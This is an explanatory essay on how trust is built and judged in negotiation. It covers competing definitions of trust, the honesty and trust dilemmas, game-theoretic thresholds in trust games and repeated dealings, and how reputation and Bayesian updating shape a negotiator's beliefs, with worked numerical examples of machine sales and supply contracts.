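# How trust is built and repaired in negotiation

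## What trust means in a negotiation and why it matters

Trust in a negotiation is one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the other because it expects the other to act well. It matters because both parties can usually do better by telling each other what they want and keeping their promises, but each risks the other using that information against it or breaking a promise. Social psychologists, economists and management scholars have studied this problem since the 1950s, but they still disagree about what trust consists of, whether it improves agreements, and whether people can restore it after a lie.

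### A price and a delivery date

An invented example shows most of the difficulty. A factory wants to buy a machine, and the buyer and seller must agree on a price between $100,000 and $120,000 and a delivery date two to ten weeks away. Each values the possible deals on a scale of 100 points. The seller is short of cash, so the highest price is worth 80 points to him and the latest delivery date 20, with his points falling evenly to zero at the other end of each range. The buyer has an idle production line, so delivery in two weeks is worth 80 points to her and the lowest price 20. If they don't agree, each can accept a rival offer worth 35 points.

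Neither the buyer nor the seller knows what the other values, so the obvious settlement is to meet in the middle on both issues, at $110,000 and six weeks. The seller then scores 40 points for price and 10 for delivery, and the buyer scores 10 for price and 40 for delivery. This looks fair, but both would do better if the buyer paid the full $120,000 and the seller delivered in two weeks. Each would give up an issue worth 20 points and get all of an issue worth 80, for a total of 80 points instead of 50.

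If price were the only issue, every dollar the seller gained would cost the buyer a dollar. Researchers call bargaining over a fixed amount distributive negotiation. In integrative negotiation, the parties increase the amount by trading concessions on issues they value differently. Tomlinson, Dineen and Lewicki (2009), in *Trust congruence among integrative negotiators as a predictor of joint-behavioral outcomes*, call this logrolling, the common name for it. Here it raises the joint outcome, the total value of the agreement to both parties, from 100 points to 160.

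The trade can happen only if someone says what they care about. Suppose the buyer goes first and admits that the idle line is costing her a lot and that price is secondary. An honest seller answers that price is what he needs, and they make the trade. A less honest seller says he would have to pay overtime and put off other customers, so the best he can do is six weeks, and only at $120,000. She believes him, compares the offer with her fallback, and signs. She scores 40 and he scores 90.

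| What the parties do | Settlement | Seller | Buyer | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their priorities to themselves | $110,000, six weeks | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both reveal them | $120,000, two weeks | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Buyer reveals, seller misleads | $120,000, six weeks | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Seller reveals, buyer misleads | $110,000, two weeks | 40 | 90 | 130 |

When only one party is honest, the combined total still rises from 100 points to 130. But the liar gains 40 points and the honest party loses 10, so the honest party would have done better to say nothing.

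*Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations* (Kong, Dirks and Ferrin, 2014) divides negotiators' behaviour into integrative and distributive. Integrative behaviours include exchanging information about preferences and proposing packages of issues. Distributive behaviours include making extreme offers, disclosing information selectively and accepting concessions without making any in return. Most negotiations call for some of each. The important difference for trust is that integrative behaviour makes a negotiator vulnerable, while distributive behaviour is self-protective.

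### What to reveal and what to believe

The buyer therefore has to decide how much to reveal. If she tells the seller everything, he may exploit it, and if she tells him nothing, they will probably split the difference and leave 60 points unclaimed. She also has to decide how much of what he says to believe. If she had believed nothing, she would have avoided the deceitful seller but turned away the honest one. The seller faces the same two decisions about her. In the recorded lecture *Trust in negotiation*, Lewicki (2013) calls these decisions the dilemma of honesty and the dilemma of trust. The social psychologist Harold Kelley had described the dilemma of trust in 1966.

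*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* presents a theoretical model in which experienced bargainers beat novices at dividing a fixed amount, especially when they know the other side's preferences and the stakes are high. If the model is right, revealing preferences is riskiest when the other side is experienced.

An honest seller may not be believed just because he says he is honest. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, explain why with an imaginary country, Metopia, whose inhabitants are rational, care only for their own welfare and feel no guilt about deceiving anyone. A Metopian gains by making her bargaining position look stronger than it is, so listeners discount what she says, including the parts that are true. To convince anyone, she has to do something that a weaker bargainer would not want to copy, such as holding out for weeks or risking the whole deal.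 Distrust in Metopia therefore wastes time and prevents agreements even when nobody has lied.

Real people seem to be more honest than Metopians, and more honest than other people expect. In *Honesty is Such a Lonely Word*, Garber-Lachish, Moran and colleagues (2022) ran four studies with a total of 933 online workers and management students. Some participants acted as the seller of a second-hand device, and others predicted what such a seller would do. Most sellers were honest, although the predictors largely expected deception. The researchers attribute the gap to people overestimating how much greed motivates others and underestimating how much moral concerns do. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) starts from the same two dilemmas and proposes a similar gap. Selling a gadget in a study differs greatly from selling a factory machine, so the share of honest sellers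 may not carry over. But if people also underestimate honesty in real negotiations, many negotiators are rejecting true statements.

### Three definitions of trust

The first of the standard definitions of trust comes from the social psychologist Morton Deutsch. In *Trust and suspicion* (1958), he says that a person trusts that something will happen if he expects it and the expectation leads him to act in a way that he thinks will hurt him more if he is wrong than it will help him if he is right. Deutsch thus adds to the everyday idea of confidence the condition that the person has more to lose than to gain. By this definition, somebody who spends a dollar on a lottery ticket is gambling rather than trusting, because he risks little for a chance at a great deal. In *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships*, Lewicki and Bunker list the conditions that Deutsch attached to a trusting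 choice in 1960: the future course of events is uncertain, the outcome depends on how others behave, and the possible harm outweighs the possible benefit.

Deutsch's definition covers events of any kind, including those that no person brings about, and it ties trust to the trusting person's behaviour. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust more narrowly as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", given an expectation that the other will do something specific that matters to the first party, and "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They call the party who takes the risk the trustor and the party who can honour or exploit that trust the trustee, who must be an identifiable person with a will of their own. Willingness to take a risk is separate from taking it, so a person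 can trust someone before acting on that trust.

The clause about monitoring matters most in a negotiation. Mayer and colleagues note that people often cooperate without trust, for instance because a powerful manager will punish cheating. With a heavy penalty for late delivery in the contract, our buyer could rely on the date even while believing the seller is dishonest. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Their example is a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict what he will do, so nobody brings him bad news.

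The third definition comes from a 1998 review by Denise Rousseau, Sim Sitkin, Ronald Burt and Colin Camerer, who were looking for common ground between economists, psychologists and sociologists. They called trust a psychological state comprising "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour. Their definition combined two ideas that other scholars had used separately, the willingness to be vulnerable and the good opinion of the other party, in a form that several disciplines could accept. Kong and colleagues adopt it for negotiation because it presupposes risk and interdependence, which every negotiation involves. A drawback of combining the two ideas is that a person can have one without the other. A seller may think the buyer perfectly honest and still refuse to show her his accounts, because one leak would ruin him.

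Some writers on bargaining use "trust" in none of these senses. Ross and LaCroix (1996), in *Multiple Meanings of Trust in Negotiation Theory and Research*, found that the word could refer to a lasting personality trait or a temporary state, and that the state could be a cooperative motive, a predictable pattern of behaviour or a problem-solving attitude. Ferrin, in *Research on Negotiation and Trust*, criticises studies that measure trust with a single question about how much the respondent trusted the other party, without establishing what the respondent took "trust" to mean. So two experiments that both report an effect of "trust" may have measured different things.

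It helps to distinguish trust from trustworthiness, the qualities that make a party deserve trust, which researchers usually list as ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust is held by the trustor, while trustworthiness belongs to the trustee, and each negotiator is both. The two parties may also trust each other to different degrees. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that one party may trust the other very little but still cultivate the other's trust in order to exploit it.

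### Hidden types and a threshold

Economists describe the same problem in terms of information. A negotiation has incomplete information when a party does not know the other's preferences, costs or character. In the 1960s the game theorist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse such situations by giving each player a type, meaning a set of hidden characteristics. The other player assigns probabilities to the possible types and revises them after seeing what the player does. The seller of the machine might be a type who cares about price or one who cares about delivery, and he might respond to candour with candour or take advantage of it. If the buyer knew his type, she would no longer face either dilemma.

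The trust game isolates the part of trust that concerns character. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced its best-known form in 1995. Two strangers each receive $10. The trustor may send any part of her $10 to the trustee, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then decides how much, if anything, to send back, and the game ends. If she sends *x* and he returns *y*, she finishes with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and he with 10 + 3*x* − *y*.

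A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and the two end up with $20 in total when they could have had $40. In the machine example, sending money corresponds to revealing priorities, the tripling to the gains from trade, and returning money to answering honestly. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, note that real trustors do send money, often a good deal of it.

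With only two possible responses, honour or betrayal, the trustor's choice comes down to one line of algebra. Let *b* be what she gains if the trustee honours her trust, *c* what she loses if he betrays it, and *p* the probability that he honours it. On average, trusting brings her *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is above zero when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose a supplier ships goods that cost her $6,000 in return for a promise of $10,000. If the customer pays, she gains $4,000, and if he disappears, she loses $6,000. Here *b* is $4,000 and *c* is $6,000, so the threshold is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. On average, shipping gains her $1,000 if the chance of payment is 70% and loses her $1,000 if it is 50%.

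For the buyer of the machine, the threshold is much lower. Silence would bring her 50 points. Candour would bring her 30 more than that if the seller honours it and 10 fewer if he does not, so it raises her expected score whenever the probability that he will honour it is above 10/40, or 0.25. Deutsch would not have called this trust, because her possible loss is smaller than her possible gain. His condition amounts to *c* > *b*, which always puts the threshold above one half. Mayer and colleagues would count it, because they require only that something important be at risk.

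The formula also shows two ways to make a risky deal worth doing. The supplier can become surer of the customer, which raises *p*. Or she can ask for a $4,000 deposit, which cuts her possible loss to $2,000 without changing her possible gain, and so lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.33. With the deposit, she can make the sale without thinking any better of him. The formula doesn't cover how a negotiator arrives at *p*, which is the subject of much of the disagreement about trust.

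### From Deutsch's laboratory to the 1990s

For his 1958 article, Deutsch checked half a dozen or more leading social psychology textbooks and did not find the word "trust" in any of their indexes. As far as he knew, nobody had studied it by experiment before. His main tool was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The sale of the machine has this form when the parties decide at the same moment whether to be candid. If the other party is candid, a party gets 90 points for misleading and 80 for being candid. If the other party misleads, a party gets 50 for misleading and 40 for being candid. But two candid parties get 80 each, while two misleading ones get only 50 each.

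In an experiment published in 1960, Deutsch led participants to believe that their partner was cooperative, competitive or simply self-interested. Those who expected a cooperative partner cooperated significantly more often than those who expected a competitive one. Among those who expected a self-interested partner, cooperation depended largely on the situation. Experimenters in this tradition took cooperative moves as the sign of trust, but Lewicki and colleagues point out that a player may also change moves out of boredom or by mistake.

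Ferrin notes that research on negotiation and research on trust both go back to Deutsch. Deutsch's 1949 theory of cooperation and competition gave negotiation scholars their central idea, interests, and his 1958 article gave trust scholars theirs, vulnerability. The two fields then developed separately. Roy Lewicki, who trained under Deutsch and became a leading writer on trust in negotiation, recalled in a 2017 interview with Nicole Gillespie, *Trust dynamics and repair*, that after the early 1970s the topic nearly disappeared from the research literature for almost twenty years. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's 1965 study of labour negotiations, which covered both distributive and integrative bargaining, seldom mentioned trust. Lewicki wrote about lying in negotiation in 1983 without connecting it to trust.

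The revival began in the early 1990s, partly by accident. Two of Lewicki's fellow students, Jeff Rubin and Barbara Bunker, were putting together a volume in Deutsch's honour with a chapter on each topic he had studied, and Lewicki and Bunker wrote the one on trust. At about the same time, Debra Shapiro, Blair Sheppard and Lisa Cheraskin wrote "Business on a Handshake" (1992), which Lewicki credits with opening new ways of thinking about trust in organisational relationships. He says nearly all earlier theory had concerned one-off transactions, such as a single sale.

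### Four views

Research on trust in negotiation has produced four views. Many economists and game theorists hold that trust is a judgement about incentives, and that a negotiator trusts the other party when she calculates that they have more to gain by keeping their word than by breaking it. Mayer and colleagues, like many psychologists, think trust rests on beliefs about the other party's character: whether they are able, well-disposed and honest. Lewicki and Bunker argue that trust changes in kind as a relationship deepens, starting as calculation and sometimes growing into a bond in which each party takes on the other's aims. Lewicki and Maura Stevenson applied this idea to negotiation in 1997. Other scholars think good agreements need little trust, since contracts, checks and well-designed offers can take its place. The economist Oliver Williamson even wrote in 1993 that "trust is irrelevant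 to commercial exchange".

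## The view that trust is a judgement about incentives

Many economists think that the buyer of the machine should decide whether to trust the seller by asking what he would lose if he misled her and she found out, and that she need not ask whether he is a good man. On this view, trusting him means judging that he would do better by keeping his word than by breaking it.

In *Social Capital and Economic Performance* (2002), the economist Partha Dasgupta uses "trust" for situations where a person's best choice depends on what someone else does, and she has to choose before she can observe what that is. He also includes facts that only the other side knows, so his account covers the seller's story about overtime as well as his promise to deliver. A promise alone gives no reason to trust. The buyer should believe it only if she expects that the seller, given his character and his options, will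 choose to keep it when the time comes. So she has to work out what he would do once he had her money, and then decide whether to pay him.

The political theorist Russell Hardin called this kind of trust "encapsulated interest". In a 2002 book quoted in InterPARES Trust's *Citations*, he wrote that I trust you because you value our relationship and so "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". Hardin's idea requires more than two people happening to want the same thing. A seller who delivers early to clear his warehouse will deliver late once it is empty. If he delivers early because he wants the buyer's next order, her wishes give him a reason to act. Writers on deterrence-based trust start from the penalty instead, arguing that people keep their word when losing the relationship would hurt them more than a quick gain would help them.

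Few of these writers think that incentives are all that matters. *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science* (Bigley and Pearce, 1998) describes the sociologist Diego Gambetta as treating trust as a calculated decision that takes account of the other person's qualities as well as the constraints on them. But in this view willingness to be vulnerable follows from the calculation, whereas Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness itself.

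### When honesty pays

Suppose that after the sale the buyer pays the seller $18,000 at the start of each year to maintain the machine. The work costs him $9,000, so he clears $9,000 if he does it and $18,000 if he doesn't. She can tell if he neglects the machine but couldn't prove it in court. If he neglects it once, she never pays him in advance again.

Let *T* be what the seller keeps by cheating once, *R* what he earns each year by keeping faith, and *d* the weight he puts on the next year. If *d* is 0.8, a dollar next year is worth 80 cents to him now. Honest work brings him *R* this year, *dR* from next year, *d*²*R* from the year after, and so on. Call the total *V*. A year from now he will face the same endless series, so *V* = *R* + *dV*, which gives *V* = *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings him *T* and then nothing. He therefore keeps faith when

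*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T*, or equivalently *d* ≥ 1 − *R*/*T*.

With *R* at 9 and *T* at 18, the threshold is 0.5. A seller with a weight of 0.8 compares $45,000 from honest work with $18,000 from cheating, and does the work. If his firm is in trouble and his weight falls to 0.4, honest work is worth $15,000 and he cheats, though his character may not have changed. The 2016 study notes *Kreps (1990)* derive the same threshold for a trust game devised by the Stanford economist David Kreps, using payoffs of 1 for honouring trust and 2 for abusing it.

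The buyer may not know *d*, the seller's weight on the future, so *p* is her estimate of the probability that it is above the threshold. Say the maintenance is worth $25,000 to her. She gains $7,000 if he does the work and loses $18,000 if he doesn't, so paying makes sense based on the first year alone if *p* is above 18/25, or 0.72.

This depends on her carrying out her threat to stop paying. Dasgupta insists that a threat must be credible to deter anyone, and this one is credible as long as she expects more neglect, because paying would then waste her money. But if the seller apologises and proposes a fresh start, both would gain by resuming, and he may foresee that she will agree. The sooner he expects her to resume, the more weight he must give to future income to stay honest. If he expects to lose only one year's business, cheating gains him $9,000 now and costs him $9,000 a year later,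 so he cheats whenever *d* is below 1. If he expects to lose two years' business, he stays honest when *d* is about 0.62 or more.

The condition makes lasting honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If the buyer never pays in advance, and the seller would neglect the machine of anyone who did, neither gains by changing course alone. This illustrates what game theorists call the folk theorem, which states that repeated play can sustain many outcomes, good and bad, when players are patient enough. Dasgupta argues that the parties' beliefs about each other determine which outcome they get. He also warns that a lasting relationship can leave one party worse off than if that party had never been locked in, even when everyone keeps their word.

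### Partners who leave and partners who talk

The weight *d* combines the seller's patience with the chance that the two sides will keep dealing with each other. Suppose he values next year's dollar at 95 cents but thinks there is an even chance that the factory will move away. His weight is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and he cheats. If the chance of a move is one in ten, his weight is 0.855 and he does the work. Dasgupta therefore assumes that people are far-sighted and cannot easily stop dealing with each other.

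Trust is harder to sustain if the seller can cheat, leave, and find a new customer who has never heard of him. If strangers pay him in advance from the start, he can collect $18,000 every year by cheating, and no degree of patience will keep him honest. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2005), in *Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse a large society in which players may quit their partners and meet strangers who know nothing of their past. They find that a stable way of playing must include some periods of trust-building. In the maintenance contract, suppose new customers give a seller no profitable work for his first two years. A seller who cheats and moves on has to go through those two years again, so he stays honest if his weight is at least 0.62, just as he would with a buyer who punished him for two years. The drawback of letting people leave is that honest newcomers also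 have to go through the two years without profit.

Gossip has the opposite effect. Cheating one customer gains the seller $9,000 today. If *m* customers leave him as a result, he loses *m* × $9,000 in every later year, which is worth *m* × $9,000 × *d*/(1 − *d*) to him now. He stays honest when *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *m*). The threshold is again 0.5 with one customer, but it falls to 0.25 with three customers who all hear of the cheating. The same formula covers poor observation: if the buyer notices neglect only half the time, *m* is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.67. Gossip protects customers best when the seller can cheat only one of them at a time. If he can cheat all three on the same day, he gains $27,000 and loses $27,000 a year, so the threshold goes back up to 0.5.

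Other people may have little reason to join a boycott, since refusing to deal with a cheat loses them business. Dasgupta (2012), in *New Frontiers of Cooperation in the Economy*, draws an answer from places such as rural sub-Saharan Africa, where people lend to each other far from any court. Members of the community deal with those who follow its rule and shun those who break it, including anyone who fails to shun a rule-breaker. If everybody else follows the rule, each person does best by following it too. Charness (2011) considers repeated play a fairly close match for small societies, where people meet often and know each other, but expects it to break down in larger ones unless something else supports it.

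### A name as a hostage

In a larger society, a firm's name can take the place of gossip. Dasgupta treats reputation as a capital asset that people build by giving up gains now to own something valuable later. In his example, even an owner close to retirement has a reason to stay honest until he sells. If customers deal only with firms that have a clean record, nobody will buy a firm that customers have caught cheating. The name serves as a hostage because his customers can destroy its value.

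Kreps took this further by separating the name from the person who holds it. Suppose a series of owners each run the maintenance firm for one year, buying the name at the start and selling it at the end. An honest owner earns $9,000 and gets back what he paid for the name. A cheat earns $18,000 but is left with a worthless name. Leaving interest aside, honesty pays as long as the name costs more than $9,000, even though no owner stays for a second year. According to the study notes on Kreps, the weakness of this arrangement is that the name has value only because everyone believes it does. If customers stop caring about names, the owner no longer has a valuable name to lose by cheating.

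Kreps mainly had employment in mind. Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective* that no contract can cover everything that will come up in a job, so one side, usually the employer, has to decide as things arise. Employees accept this if the employer has a reputation for fairness that it wants to keep. But they also need to be able to tell whether a decision was fair, and Kreps thought a firm's culture consisted partly of principles simple enough for everyone to judge by. The same problem comes up in any long contract, because a reputation can't deter a breach if the two sides disagree about what counts as one.

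### A known last round

Repetition stops supporting trust if both sides know when it will end. Suppose they know the factory will close in five years, and the seller cares only about money. In the fifth year he has no future business to protect, so he will neglect the machine. The buyer foresees this and won't pay. Nothing he does in the fourth year can therefore win him a fifth year's payment, so he will neglect the machine that year too, and again she won't pay. The same reasoning applies to the third year, the second and the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It leads to the same result as a single meeting, however many years the contract lasts.

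The argument fails if the two sides do not know which year will be the last, because any year might then be followed by another. In 1982 Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that it can also fail if one player has a small doubt about the other's character. If the buyer thinks the seller might be someone who always does the work, a selfish seller has a reason to do it too, because neglecting it for one year would reveal that he is selfish.

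The buyer needs only a little doubt that the seller is selfish. In the last year a selfish seller does nothing, so she pays only if she thinks the chance that he is honest is at least 0.72. In the year before, a selfish seller will sometimes do the work to improve her opinion of him. If she starts with an estimate *q* that he is honest, and he does the work, Bayes's rule raises her estimate to *q* divided by the overall probability that a seller in his position does the work. That probability must be at least 0.72 for her to pay this year, and her new estimate must be at least 0.72 for her to pay next year. Both are possible if *q* is at least 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. Each extra year multiplies this minimum by 0.72. With ten years to go, she can pay if she thinks there is about a 4% chance that he is honest, provided his weight on the future is at least 0.5.

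A selfish seller may work faithfully for years and cheat near the end of the relationship. Dasgupta (1988), in *Trust as a Commodity*, argued more generally that honest and dishonest people both invest in their reputations and may behave alike. After several good years with a supplier, a buyer has learned that honesty has been profitable for the supplier so far, but much less about what the supplier will do when it stops being profitable.

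### What a negotiator should do about it

A negotiator who accepts this view tries to change the other side's incentives before she worries about its sincerity. She can shorten the rounds. A seller who gives next year a weight of 0.4 will cheat on an annual payment, but if she pays quarterly and checks the machine each quarter, his weight on the next quarter is about 0.8, well above the threshold. She can link deals by also buying spare parts and the next machine from him, with the orders due at different times so that he can't cheat on all of them at once. She can avoid a fixed final date by renewing the contract before it runs out. She can also pick a partner with a reputation to protect and let him know that her trade association will hear how the deal went.

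The least obvious advice is not to push for the lowest possible price on a promise the buyer can't enforce, because a seller who makes very little profit has little to lose by cheating and may be less reliable. If the buyer bargains the seller down from $18,000 to $12,000, the seller clears $3,000 by working and $12,000 by cheating, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At $20,000 it would be 0.45.

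A popular piece of advice is to cooperate on the first move and then copy whatever the other side does. Lewicki and colleagues trace it to research on simple choice games. In the maintenance contract, copying is too mild a penalty, because withholding one payment for one year of neglect doesn't cover the $9,000 the seller gained.

### Strangers who trust once

The main objection to this view is that people in trust experiments trust and repay strangers they will never meet again, even though they have no future business and often no reputation to protect. In *Taking corporate culture seriously*, Arce calls Kreps's trust game a leading example of the gap between what theorists predict and how people play.

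One reply is that the players bring their habits into the laboratory. Dasgupta cites evolutionary psychologists who argue that life in small bands of hunter-gatherers left people with a general disposition to reciprocate, and others who attribute it to upbringing. If a person will deal again with almost everyone she meets, returning favours is a good rule, and she may follow it even in the rare case when she won't. This explains the players' behaviour by past incentives, but it also means that they aren't calculating in the laboratory.

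Another reply is to include more than money in the payoffs. Bracht and Feltovich note in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* that the prediction of no investment assumes players care only about their own money, which game theory doesn't require. In Anderlini and Terlizzese's *Equilibrium trust* (2017), cheating carries a personal cost that differs from one person to the next. Trustors who are cheated more often than they expected trust less, until their beliefs are correct. On this approach, the maintenance seller does the work even in his last year if a bad conscience would cost him more than $9,000.

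This preserves the mathematics, but if every good deed counts as avoiding guilt, no behaviour could contradict the view. The view makes a testable claim only if conscience has a limit, so that people who resist a small temptation give in to a large one. Dasgupta believes conscience has such a limit. He lists affection and an honest disposition among the grounds for believing a promise, but expects some people to cheat when the gain is large relative to the seriousness of the offence.

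The philosopher Lawrence Becker made a different complaint, that trust of Hardin's kind amounts to knowledge of other people or power over them. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, replies with Hardin's case of a gunman. The gunman has power over his victim and knows that the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, but nobody would say that the gunman trusts the victim. This shows that power and trust are different, but it doesn't fully answer the worry behind the complaint. A buyer who relies on a seller only because he fears losing her orders might say that she trusts the arrangement and not the man. If conscience counts among his payoffs, she also has to judge the man, because she can't tell from her orders how much guilt he would feel.

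## The view that trust is a belief about the other party's character

According to Mayer and colleagues, someone buying a machine would first judge the seller's ability, goodwill and honesty. Game theorists can put a belief about honesty into numbers by using Harsanyi's types. The seller may be an honest type, who keeps his word even when breaking it would benefit him, or an exploitative type, who breaks it whenever that benefits him. The buyer doesn't know which type he is, but she starts with an estimate of the probability that he is honest and revises it as she sees what he does.

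### Learning from conduct

A supplier can ship goods that cost her $6,000 in return for a promise of $10,000. The customer is new and wants a single shipment, so the prospect of later orders gives him no reason to pay. He will pay if he is honest and take the goods without paying if he is exploitative. She puts the chance that he is honest at 0.4, but she needs at least 0.6 to break even. Shipping would lose her $2,000 on average, so she keeps the goods. To change her mind, he has to do something that an exploitative customer would be less likely to do than an honest one.

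Suppose that every honest customer would do it, and that a share *f* of exploitative customers would do it too. Bayes's rule puts her new estimate at

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*f*),

which is the chance of meeting an honest customer divided by the chance of meeting any customer who acts this way.

| What the customer does | Exploitative customers who would do the same | Her new estimate | Does she ship? |
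|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to pay | All | 0.40 | No |
| Collects the goods at his own expense | Half | 0.57 | No |
| Spends heavily on adapting his warehouse to her goods | One in ten | 0.87 | Yes |

If her starting estimate is 0.4, she needs to see the customer do something that fewer than four in nine exploitative customers would copy. Pressing for stricter payment terms does not give her this evidence, because a customer who does not intend to pay will sign any terms.

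A promise carries some information if lying bothers people who would otherwise cheat. In *The aversion to lying* (Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2009), sellers who knew their own skill wrote to buyers who did not. The sellers disliked lying, especially when the lie was bigger or the promise stronger. They lied less when they wrote messages in their own words than when they used ready-made promises. If one in five would-be cheats won't tell a plain lie, the customer's promise raises the supplier's estimate from 0.4 to 0.45. That is still too low for her to ship, but she should ask him to put the promise in his own words.

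Good conduct under a heavy penalty reveals no more about character than an empty promise does. If a bank guarantees the payment and would ruin anyone who defaulted, both types of customer pay, so the supplier's estimate stays at 0.4 no matter how many invoices they settle. She learns about a customer's character only when the customer has an opportunity to cheat.

Conduct is also an imperfect guide to character, since honest people sometimes pay late. Suppose honest customers pay late one time in ten and exploitative ones six times in ten. A payment on time raises her estimate of the probability that a customer is honest from 0.4 to 0.6, while a late one cuts it to 0.1. After a late payment, it takes three on-time payments in a row to bring her estimate back above 0.4. On these numbers trust falls faster than it grows, because exploitative customers often pay on time and honest ones seldom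 pay late.

### Why exploitative people keep their word for so long

The maintenance contract with a known last year showed that even a small chance that the other party is honest can be enough to support trust. The supplier's case shows how an exploitative customer behaves during the relationship if he wants more than one shipment.

The goods are worth $16,000 to the customer. He gains $6,000 from a shipment if he pays and $16,000 if he doesn't. Both sides know how many shipments remain, and one default ends the relationship. The supplier's current estimate of his honesty is *q*, and her threshold, *t*, is 0.6.

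With one shipment left, an exploitative customer will not pay, so she ships only if *q* is at least 0.6.

With two shipments left and *q* below 0.6, the stable pattern is for exploitative customers to pay for the first some of the time, just often enough that a payment raises her estimate to exactly 0.6. She is then indifferent about sending the last shipment. If she sends it with probability 5/8, its value to an exploitative customer is 5/8 of $16,000, or $10,000, which equals what he pays for the first. If exploitative customers always paid for the first shipment, payment would leave her estimate unchanged, she would refuse the last shipment, and they would have paid for no benefit. If they never paid, payment would prove honesty and she would certainly ship again, so an exploitative customer would do better to pay $10,000 now and take $16,000 of goods for free next time.

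She will make the first of the two shipments only if the overall chance of payment is also at least 0.6. As in the maintenance contract, each extra round therefore multiplies the minimum estimate by her threshold, so with *n* shipments left she ships if

*q* ≥ *t*ⁿ.

With a threshold of 0.6, the minimum is 0.36 with two shipments left, 0.22 with three, 0.13 with four and about 0.08 with five. If her estimate is above the minimum for the next shipment, an exploitative customer pays, and she learns nothing. If it is below, he pays just often enough that a payment raises her estimate to that minimum.

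Now suppose she expects a hundred shipments and thinks that the customer has only a 10% chance of being honest.

| Shipments left | Her estimate that he is honest | Chance that an exploitative customer pays | Her estimate if he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 6 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 54% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 49% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 38% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0% | |

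A seller ships 95 times to a buyer she thinks is probably a crook, is paid each time, and makes $380,000. Her opinion of him has not changed, because a crook would have paid too. She begins to learn about his character from his payments only when the last shipment is close enough to tempt him to cheat. From the fourth-last shipment on, she is barely willing to ship, so the relationship may end before he cheats her. An observer would say that she trusts him, and by Mayer's definition she may, though she does not think he is a good man.

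Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out this rule for the opposite kind of reputation, one for toughness. In their model, a chain store faces a rival in one town after another and must choose each time between sharing the market and fighting a costly price war. If the rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, even a store that hates it will fight to keep them away. In their example, a chance of one in a thousand is enough as long as more than ten towns remain. The same reasoning can explain why a negotiator always walks out over small sums. Kreps and Wilson also found that when both sides have a reputation for toughness to protect, they may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other is about to give in.

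In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) applied the idea to cooperation. Two players meet for a known number of rounds. In each round, both get 1 point if they both cooperate and nothing if they both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets, say, 1.5 points and the other loses 1. One player, Column, thinks there is a 10% chance that the other, Row, can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's last move.

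If a selfish Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column knows he is selfish, and neither cooperates again. Departing therefore earns Row at most 1.5 points and then nothing. Column can cooperate until Row first refuses, which with *n* rounds left is worth at least 0.1*n* − 1 points on average. Row's score under tit-for-tat stays within 2.5 points of Column's, so the least he can expect also rises by about a tenth of a point with each remaining round. With more than 72 rounds left, copying tit-for-tat is certain to beat refusing. In a game of a thousand rounds, a selfish Row therefore imitates an honest one for more than 900. Kreps and colleagues note that their bound is loose and that imitation would normally last longer.

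The kind of doubt matters, however. Suppose Column is sure to be selfish, and the only question is whether Row enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting Column. Kreps and colleagues show that both players then refuse to cooperate throughout the game. If each has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also never start. So it helps a negotiator much more to suspect that the other side will return good treatment and punish bad than to suspect only that the other side is nice.

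Row and Column may keep cooperating even when Column knows that Row is selfish, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row pretends to be a reciprocator, and Column pretends to believe him, because both benefit. So a negotiator can't conclude from a partner's trusting behavior that the partner thinks well of her.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in the laboratory and found that it predicted play well. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested it in a lending game.

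### Reassurance and small beginnings

An honest customer who doesn't have 95 shipments in which to prove himself needs a quicker way to show that he is honest. An expensive gesture isn't enough by itself. If he wants only one shipment, he gains $6,000 from being trusted, while a swindler gains $16,000 and can afford a more expensive gesture.

The honest customer can outspend the swindler if he has more to gain from the relationship. Suppose he plans six yearly orders, worth $36,000 to him in total, and the swindler plans to steal one order and vanish. The honest customer can spend $20,000 on equipment that handles only this supplier's goods and still profit, but the swindler would lose $4,000. This doesn't keep out a patient cheat, who pays for five orders and steals the sixth, making $46,000 before the cost of the equipment.

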